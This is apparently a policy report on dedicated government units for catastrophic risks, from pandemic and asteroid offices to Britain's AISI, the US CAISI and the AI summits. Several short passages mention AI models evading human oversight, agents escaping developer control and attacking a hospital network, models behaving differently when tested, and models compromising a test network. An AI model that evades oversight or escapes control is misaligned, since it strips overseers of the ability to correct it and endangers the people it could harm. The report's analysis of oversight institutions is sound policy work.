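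The lack of another Deepwater Horizon does not prove that the split worked, either. The old agency had one blowout on that scale in its 28 years. If the annual risk had stayed at one in 28, the chance of going the next fifteen years without another would still have been a little under 60%.

The split also caused problems. Leasing and safety officials now have to pass plans and data between two bureaus. In 2011 Congress's auditors put Interior's management of oil and gas on their list of high-risk programmes, partly because the department was reorganising that work while still having to do it.

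### How often agencies disappear

A special unit can protect a concern only while the unit exists, and US federal agencies close more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period. That is 59%, as *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly reports, though Lewis's article gives 62%. An earlier study had found that agencies rarely close, but it tracked only those that existed in 1923, so it missed any that were created and closed later.

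Lewis then estimated what raises or lowers an agency's risk of closing in a given year. Some of the results bear directly on how to protect a unit:

- Agencies created by statute ran about half the risk of those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began raised the risk by about 67%.
- When one party controlled both Congress and the White House, the risk was about twice as high as under divided government.
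- War raised the risk about two and a half times, because presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilise.
- A separate line in the budget made little detectable difference.

The last result is only weak evidence against the idea that reserved money keeps a unit alive, because Lewis used the budget line as a rough sign of size and 62% of the agencies had one. The result for statutes is stronger, but it doesn't clearly show that a statute helps an agency survive. Congress passes laws for agencies that already have broad support, and that support would protect them anyway.

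Closing an agency seldom ends its work. In 1995, for instance, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, its location and its mix of functions, even if much of the staff carried on elsewhere. Lewis also left out advisory bodies and offices too small for the government's official manual, the kinds of office presidents often set up for rare disasters.

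### The White House pandemic offices

Pandemic preparedness has had its own White House unit several times. The Clinton administration created a health security post in the National Security Council in 1998. The Bush administration dropped it in early 2001 and brought it back after the anthrax attacks that autumn, and Barack Obama's staff merged it into other work in 2009. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Obama created a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense in 2016. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, dissolved it and moved most of its staff and duties into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

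When Covid-19 arrived, Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate under Obama, wrote in the *Washington Post* that closing it had left the White House without a senior official whose whole job was to spot an epidemic and push the government to act. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that its experts had continued the same work and that combining overlapping offices had made them more effective.

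Morrison has a point about information. National Security Council staff were warning about the virus in January 2020, and Trump restricted travel from China at the end of the month. The worst early failure was the lack of working tests, which came after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty kits and regulators were slow to let other laboratories use their own. Cameron's argument is stronger on what came next. Someone had to notice in early February that testing had stalled, then press three or four agencies every day until it was fixed. A senior official who also handled nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons had less time to do this than the head of a dedicated unit would have had.

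Nobody can tell whether a separate directorate would have saved many lives, since it would still have needed a president who wanted to act. President Biden restored it in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to run it. More than half of America's Covid deaths came after that date, when vaccines were becoming available, and few people would blame the directorate for them. Both sides have assumed, rather than shown, how the reorganisations affected the death toll.

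To make the government's pandemic work more secure, Congress passed a law in December 2022 creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired general. By Lewis's figures, being created by statute should have halved its risk of closing. But when Trump returned in January 2025, his administration left it almost without staff. Gerald Parker, the official then responsible for biosecurity at the White House, resigned that July. The law remained in place, but Congress can't easily make a president staff a White House office, and under Lewis's method an office with no staff still counts as surviving.

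### Britain's lead department and its Vaccine Taskforce

Britain gives each risk on its national register to a lead department, which plans for it and coordinates the others. The health department was responsible for influenza pandemics. The Covid Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that this model was unsuited to emergencies that affect the whole of society. The health department could prepare hospitals, but it had no authority over schools, borders, prisons or the economy, and nobody had planned seriously for closing them. Britain had also prepared mainly for influenza and given too little thought to stopping a different virus from spreading.

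Pandemic planning had also suffered from competition with other work. In 2016 a national exercise called Cygnus simulated a severe influenza pandemic and produced 22 lessons, of which officials had fully dealt with eight by June 2020. In 2018 and 2019 the government had moved staff from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Pandemic risk had an owner and a plan throughout, but Brexit, unlike a pandemic, had a scheduled date. Officials in the economists' multitask model would also have moved the staff.

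Hallett recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates departments on behalf of the prime minister, lead in such emergencies. She also wanted a single ministerial committee, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and an independent statutory body to advise ministers on preparedness and examine their plans. The proposed body resembles the Climate Change Committee.

In its January 2025 response, the government accepted a stronger role for the Cabinet Office in the largest emergencies, and later that year it ran a large pandemic exercise called Pegasus. It did not commit to the statutory body. The parts ministers took up quickly are ones a later government can drop without a vote in Parliament.

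The lead-department model compares poorly with Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which the government set up in the business department in April 2020 with a budget of billions of pounds. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in drugs, became its chair in May and reported directly to the prime minister. Her team of industry specialists, scientists and civil servants bought seven vaccines of several types before anyone knew which would work. In December Britain became the first Western country to approve a tested Covid vaccine. By the end of March 2021 nearly half the population had received a first dose, compared with roughly one in eight people in the European Union.

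Part of that lead had other causes. The medicines regulator reviewed trial data as they arrived, Oxford scientists had already worked on a vaccine for a related virus, and medical advisers decided to delay second doses so that more people could have a first. Still, the link between the Taskforce's structure and its results is easier to trace than in most cases, because specialists with money and authority signed contracts months before larger buyers did. America's Operation Warp Speed, which had a similar design, also got vaccines quickly.

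Separate status, money and access to the prime minister were not enough for NHS Test and Trace. The government set it up in May 2020 to find infected people and their contacts, with a budget of up to £37 billion over two years. Its head, Dido Harding, also reported to the prime minister. In March 2021 a parliamentary committee found no clear evidence of its overall effectiveness. The Taskforce had a narrower job, choosing and buying a product, and a leader who knew that industry well. Test and Trace had to persuade millions of people to stay at home, and local councils, which knew those people best, complained that it had kept them out.

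In 2022 ministers disbanded the Taskforce and moved its work to the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences. The government had already cancelled one vaccine contract and sold a manufacturing centre it had helped to fund. Bingham complained that officials had let go of the expertise and industrial contacts that made the Taskforce work. She was judging her own creation, but evaluators saw the same kind of loss when aid agencies disbanded their gender specialists. No pandemic since then has tested whether the ordinary agencies kept enough of the expertise and contacts.

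### An office for asteroids

NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office has lasted a decade under presidents of both parties. It finds asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, warns the rest of the government, and works on ways to deflect them. Asteroid strikes are a good example of a rare catastrophe, since nobody in recorded history has seen one destroy a city.

NASA's mandate to find near-Earth objects is older than its planetary defence office. In 1998 NASA agreed with Congress to find 90% of those at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it met that goal slightly late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA's budget for the search grew from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, partly because a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured well over a thousand people.

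In 2014 NASA's inspector general reported that one official was managing the agency's near-Earth object work as a loose collection of projects, without proper structure or milestones. In response, NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. Congress had set the target for finding these objects and increased funding before this dedicated unit existed, and the office was a way to spend the money properly. Its budget reached about $150 million by 2019.

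In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and cut the time it takes to orbit a larger asteroid by about 33 minutes. The mission needed a change of only 73 seconds to count as a success. Astronomers could measure the orbit before and after, and nothing else could have changed it by that much in a few days, so this is the cleanest causal evidence in any of these cases. It shows that the spacecraft worked, but it is weaker evidence on whether NASA needed a special office to build it.

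NASA missed the 2020 deadline for the search by a wide margin and has found less than half of the estimated 25,000 objects in that size range. A dedicated space telescope, NEO Surveyor, is meant to speed up the search. In 2022 NASA proposed cutting the telescope's funding steeply and delaying it by about two years, because other planetary missions needed the money. Congress restored some of the funding, and NASA now aims to launch the telescope by mid-2028.

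## What has happened to catastrophic risk on broad AI agendas?

Most of the summits, plans and task forces that governments have set up for AI cover far more than catastrophic risk, unlike NASA's asteroid office, which deals with a single danger. Catastrophic risk has generally become a lower priority on these broad agendas. In some cases officials kept endorsing the goal of reducing it but neglected it in practice, and in others a new government openly rejected the goal.

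### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain devoted the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to the safety of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, among them the United States, China and India, joined the European Union in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that people might fail to control. Their declaration also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, so the agenda was already broader than catastrophic risk, and each later host widened it further.

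| Summit | Who endorsed the text | What it contained on severe risk | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, from misuse or loss of control | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Innovation and inclusion, as equal goals with safety |
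| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | A sentence commending the earlier summits and noting companies' commitments | Jobs, energy use, market concentration, access for poorer countries |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international bodies, including the US, UK and China | General support for secure and trustworthy AI, mainly through voluntary measures | Access to computing power, skills, AI for science and development |

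The Seoul summit was more precise about severe risk than Bletchley, even though its agenda was already wider. Ministers described the capabilities they feared and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris on the level at which a risk becomes severe, but the Paris statement contained none. Sixteen companies also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Most of the large American developers published a framework in time, some in the last days before the summit, but several other signatories missed the date. Each company had to produce its own document by a deadline, whereas no single country was answerable for the governments' joint ambition.

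The host countries gained from the wider agenda. Just before the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France. In New Delhi, two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, announced plans to spend about $100 billion each on data centres and related infrastructure. AI companies gained too, because their promises became easier to keep. In New Delhi they agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. This work is useful, but it would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

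The US and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that it did not do enough on the harder questions of national security, while Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A year later the Trump administration signed the New Delhi statement, in the same week that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told delegates that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Since both camps could sign it, the New Delhi statement can't have committed either to much.

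Declarations are not binding, however, so their wording is weak evidence of what governments did. A scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, continued as the summits' agenda broadened. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and its secretariat was in Britain's AISI. New editions appeared shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The report had its own chair, staff and publication date, so it didn't depend on how much room the next host gave to safety.

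### The case for the wider agenda

Governments outside the first group had a good reason to want a different summit. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General reviewed seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Nearly all the companies that build frontier models are in China and a few rich countries, and it is hard to justify to a health minister in Malawi why the main international meeting on AI should deal only with the dangers of those companies' products.

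Indian officials also argued that exclusion is a harm in itself. A country without computing power, data in its own languages or trained people will pay others for AI or go without, and its farmers and clinics will miss whatever benefits there are. The continental strategy that the African Union adopted in 2024 similarly treats AI largely as a means of development. Exclusion is a present loss to people who have little, and their delegates have a serious reason to put it ahead of an accident that may not happen.

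Another, more practical argument is that limits on dangerous models might eventually need the cooperation of countries that host data centres or buy the models, and those countries are more likely to cooperate if they have had some say and got something in return.

None of this required the hosts to drop severe risk. In climate negotiations, poorer countries won money and help with adaptation while emissions targets stayed under negotiation. A pandemic started with the help of an AI model would also probably do the most damage where health systems are weakest. The summits could have kept a small group working on thresholds while a larger one worked on access, but each host started again with a new theme and new working groups.

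### Britain's existing regulators

In March 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices and the financial regulators with AI in banking. All regulators would apply five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles would have no legal force at first, but ministers expected to later place a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them. Central government staff would assess risks across sectors, look ahead for new ones and find gaps.

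This is a fairly pure form of mainstreaming, and it has advantages. A regulator with decades of experience overseeing pacemakers, for example, understands the harm a faulty one can do. But no sector regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model before it was used in an industry, a gap that Janjeva and colleagues had pointed out. The government partly conceded this in February 2024, when it acknowledged that the most capable models might eventually need their own binding rules.

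The government also announced £10 million that month to help regulators build their expertise, having given £100 million to the taskforce that became AISI. A House of Commons committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient. In April the regulators published their plans, which mostly described how each would handle AI in its own field. The central risk function, inside the technology department, was to build a register of AI risks across the economy, but it could not tell regulators what to do about them.

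Neither the Conservative government nor its Labour successor put the "due regard" duty into law. In July 2024 the Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but repeatedly delayed it. Ministers in both governments continued to say that frontier risks were serious, but they put little into law.

### Biden's order and what survived it

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 divided the work in much more detail, assigning over 100 specific actions to more than 50 federal bodies, by the Congressional Research Service's count. It covered civil rights, immigration, consumer protection and jobs alongside catastrophic risk. Most actions had a named agency and a deadline, typically between 30 and 365 days.

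On catastrophic risk, the Commerce Department had to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Department of Homeland Security had to study how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The White House science office had to write rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice if someone ordered part of a dangerous virus.

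A year later the White House said that agencies had completed on time every action due by then. This is the administration's own claim, and completing an action could mean only publishing a document. Still, the record is much better than gender mainstreaming's, probably because each agency had something specific to deliver by a set date.

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, along with the order on climate. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the AI order, but some of that work survived.

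| Task in Biden's order | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Reports to Commerce on very large training runs | Commerce proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 and never finalised it |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Trump ordered a revised version in May 2025; officials missed the deadline that August |
| Testing of frontier models for security risks | Continued at CAISI, with a narrower emphasis |
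| Chief AI officers and safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | The budget office rewrote its guidance in April 2025 and kept both |
| Shared computing power for researchers | Continued at the National Science Foundation |

The safeguards for agencies' own use of AI had some support in earlier laws. The computing programme served the new administration's interest in growth, and security testing fitted its concern with national security. The reporting rule had neither a law of its own nor supporters in the new White House, and it was the only one of the tasks through which the government would have learned what companies were building. Five tasks out of more than a hundred are too few to establish a general pattern, but a task's usefulness to the new government seems to have mattered at least as much as how well agencies had carried it out.

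### Fading or rejection

Agencies were carrying out Biden's order when a president who disagreed with it ended it. By contrast, the governments that proposed the Seoul thresholds and the British duty on regulators kept affirming the aim but did not deliver them.

In practice the two can look alike, because the work stops either way. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the people in charge would defend the goal if challenged in public. British ministers would have, whereas Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that the administration continued to "push back against global AI governance" at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

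The administration also opposed state AI laws. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to restrict their access to some federal funds. The order made exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI, but not for laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) doesn't list catastrophic risk among the aims of the legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. The aims it lists are protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI.

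Administrative remedies can help prevent evaporation. A government can name an owner, set a date, specify a product and pay for it. Biden's order and the companies' Seoul promises did better than the vaguer duties around them for roughly these reasons. These measures do very little against rejection, because the person who would enforce the deadline no longer wants the result. Limits on the president's control slowed the rejection in the US. Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed amid bipartisan opposition, and at the January hearing Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired a House task force on AI, said that states should keep a role of their own. The administration had to persuade judges to give effect to the order on state laws, whereas revoking Biden's order had needed only a signature.

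A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. Training and toolkits would be wasted on an administration that opposes the goal. If ministers already agree with the goal but lack staff, a public campaign against them may only make them defensive.

### The return of frontier risk in Washington

The rejection was never complete, and in 2026 the administration partly reversed it. In April Anthropic, an AI company, said it was limiting access to its Mythos model because the model could break into computer systems. On 2 June Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise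 compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The administration thus took up testing for dangerous capabilities, which Biden's officials had also wanted, but still refused to require it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make such reviews compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the Commerce Department write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and others. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological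 weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do this in the government's place. The NSA already works on cyberattacks, so the bill suits that risk best. Most of the government's expertise in biology is elsewhere, and MeriTalk's list of capabilities doesn't include a model's tendency to evade its developer's control. The bill also lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This reasonably protects companies, but it means an understaffed reviewer would approve models by default. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the bill less than two months before the end of the Congress, so they will have to start again unless it passes by early January.

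A smaller proposal would reserve money inside an existing body. In November Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, with at least $5 million available for AI-enabled testing of agencies' defences. That is only about 0.2% of the budget, but most of the aid agencies never set a minimum for their gender units.

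### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times also lists Vance and defence secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

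The Force has a very wide remit, which includes AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due in early 2027. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. According to media accounts of its charter, the Force will also consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

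The Force clearly has one of the four things a government can ring-fence, a reporting line to the top. Its leaders all have other demanding jobs, so they are closer to very senior focal points than to the staff of a dedicated unit. The Force also has to find the arguments both for and against regulation, and Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates suggests that one body should not do both. Clayton has said he expects governance to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. However, Congress created both as permanent bodies with powers to examine firms.

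Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. Lewis's findings on agency closures support Trahan's criticism, though the empty White House pandemic office shows that a statute isn't enough. A short-lived task force can still be useful if somebody acts on its report. If Congress passed a legal duty to report incidents, that duty would outlast the Force.

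### A select panel in the House

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and many of them want to regulate AI, but they disagree about which committee should do it. In the House, AI falls under several standing committees, each with other work. At one roundtable in April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee asked about federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, models that might refuse military orders, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts. Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, also asked whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Catastrophic risk came up, but one question among so many is unlikely to lead to a law.

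The House can set up a select committee for a particular subject, which would give AI its own committee. The idea has come up before, under Republicans. In February 2024 the House created a bipartisan AI task force of 24 members to write a report with principles and policy proposals (The Washington Times, 2024), and the task force published its recommendations that December. Obernolte then proposed a select committee, but he told Axios (2025) that existing committees were pushing back because they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied. The House did not create one. By December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, was accusing Republicans of having abandoned the task force, according to MLex's *US House Democrats launch 2026 commission on AI and the 'innovation economy'* (2025).

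The same objection has now come from Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report from that month that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had declined to rule one out in October. The account doesn't name the leaders, so their reasons are hard to check. They may have better reasons than protecting their jurisdictions, since standing committees have experienced staff and can write bills. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the science committee, told FedScoop that AI would be one of her priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

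The Senate is having much the same argument. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for Democratic leader to back a select committee. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of the two chambers, while Chuck Schumer, who beat him on 1 December, hasn't taken a position. Ron Wyden, due to chair the finance committee, wanted to see the specifics. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", but WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* also quotes him hoping that the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk.

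House Democrats tried this with climate change in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired the energy committee, said such panels were as useful as feathers on a fish. To satisfy him and others, Pelosi gave the new committee no power to write legislation. It held hearings and publicised the issue, while the energy committee wrote the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 and the Senate never took up. Republicans closed the select committee when they won the House back.

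A panel on AI would also have to cover data centres, jobs and children's safety, so it would ring-fence AI rather than catastrophic risk. The narrower option so far is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched in November with more than two dozen House members from both parties. It plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

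The House will decide on select committees in the rules it adopts when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. Jeffries has already tried one way of keeping the chairs' support. When he launched a Democratic commission on AI in December 2025, he made Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the science and energy committees, ex officio co-chairs, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025). But that commission could only develop policy, and neither had to give up any power to join it.

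## How have the dedicated AI units fared?

Britain and the United States have each had a dedicated unit for frontier AI since November 2023. The two units began with the same name, similar tasks and no legal power over companies. By December 2026 the British unit, AISI, had outlasted two prime ministers and received a large budget increase, while the American one, CAISI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its assessments of models.

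### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in April 2023 as a £100 million taskforce, which ministers modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. At first its job was mainly to build Britain's own capability in large AI models and encourage their use. In May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He recalled in a New York Times article that the pace of development had surprised even them. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, and the taskforce turned to the risks of frontier AI. Hogarth found that the department employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier models. At the Bletchley summit that November, Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

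The taskforce began with a broad remit, partly about growth, and became a specialist safety unit within about two months. Most of the gender units moved in the opposite direction. The taskforce's change seems to have depended heavily on one prime minister's interest, since nothing in the original design required it.

### The money

| Year | AISI | CAISI (US fiscal years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce | – |
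| 2024 | More spending from the same £100 million | $10 million |
| 2025 | £240 million settlement; annual budget of about £66 million | $10 million |
| 2026 | About £66 million, with £120 million more announced in October | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |

The two British figures for 2025 come from an opinion column in Mint. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the three American appropriations. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports the loan of $10 million over two years from a federal technology fund.

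Press comparisons of the AISI and CAISI budgets range from about six to one to nearly fifty to one. The highest ratio comes from comparing AISI's £360 million (about $480 million) with CAISI's $10 million, as the New York Times article did, but the British figure covers several years and the American figure only one. The British total includes £100 million from 2023 and £240 million from 2025.

At the same exchange rate, AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million, almost six times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and nearly nine times its $10 million without it. The first ratio matches Transformer's estimate. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. AISI's budget is therefore between six and nine times CAISI's.

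The British government announced the extra £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's annual budget will rise from £66 million to about £106 million if the Treasury spreads the money over three years, or to £90 million if it spreads it over five. The industry had asked for the increase, as the trade association techUK notes in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Few regulators can count on the companies they deal with to lobby for a bigger budget. AISI probably has this support partly because it doesn't regulate the companies.

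AISI got less than a third of the new security money. techUK puts the package at more than £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that will track weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. AISI studies the same danger before models are released. Ministers evidently favour dedicated units, but they now have several, and someone will have to decide who acts when, for example, an agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into a hospital's network.

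### Hiring specialists on government pay

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Transformer reports that this is more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at about 30 people. AISI can pay staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the civil service, but some AISI researchers turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

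Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, described other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Promotion structures are rigid, and standard practices such as hiding applicants' names can make it harder to spot someone with a rare technical skill. Security clearance is slow and restrictive, so experts who haven't lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings. This is a problem for AISI because it recruits abroad and works with intelligence agencies. AISI avoided some of the rules by piloting a scheme that approves a whole class of posts at once.

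A course that Wallich and a colleague developed at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants. He reports high demand for it, though he is not a neutral judge. Training generalists is mainstreaming work, and it's encouraging that a dedicated unit did some of it. But Britain has more than half a million civil servants, so the course has reached fewer than one in a thousand.

### A narrower mandate in 2025

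Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that AISI would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change.

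Excluding discrimination made the mandate easier to defend. A unit that handles every complaint about AI will spend most of its time on immediate ones, and other bodies, such as the equality and data protection regulators, already deal with discrimination. But people harmed by biased systems lost the help of the government's best technical team.

At the same time, Kyle gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. Fraud and abuse images already have victims, and ministers have to answer for them in Parliament every month. If money became tight, that work would be easier to justify than research on models that might one day evade control. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled this kind of competition between tasks. Kyle didn't list loss of control among the risks in his announcement, but research on it has continued so far. In July 2025 AISI launched a £15 million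 fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. AISI's researchers also study whether models notice that they are being tested and behave differently.

### Friends in government

AISI sits inside an ordinary department, so its formal reporting line is no better than that of many other offices, but its informal links are much better. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been the top AI official at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute also works with the defence ministry's laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security.

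A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 illustrates the value of these links. AISI staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC published a companion post urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

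The test had major limitations, which AISI listed. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. What happened afterwards is still useful for deciding how to organise government. Few hospital managers read technical reports on frontier models, but many follow the NCSC's advice, so AISI could reach them through the NCSC.

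These links depend more on individuals than on the institute. Leung took on her second job under Keir Starmer, and Andy Burnham is now prime minister. Beaumont was still interim director in May 2026, eight months after he started. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, which suggests that the institute still has access to Downing Street.

### No right to see anything

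AISI can't compel companies to do anything. Developers voluntarily let it test models before release but don't tell it how they trained them. When its testers break a model's safeguards, they tell the company, which tries to fix the problem. Xander Davies, who leads this team, said that companies strengthen their systems as a result. AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't easily check how often its warnings lead to changes.

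Relying on voluntary access may also make an institute cautious. A company that dislikes a published finding can be slower to share its next model, and AISI has no legal power to prevent that. AISI has still published unflattering results about several leading developers, though outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish.

AISI also has no founding law, so a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament. In October 2026 the government was still "examining stronger legal protections" against AI risks, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

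### How CAISI lost its voice

President Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test American models and also assessed foreign ones.

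CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Its problems in 2026 came from above:

- In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.
- In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.
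- In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.
- Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director, on top of running NIST.

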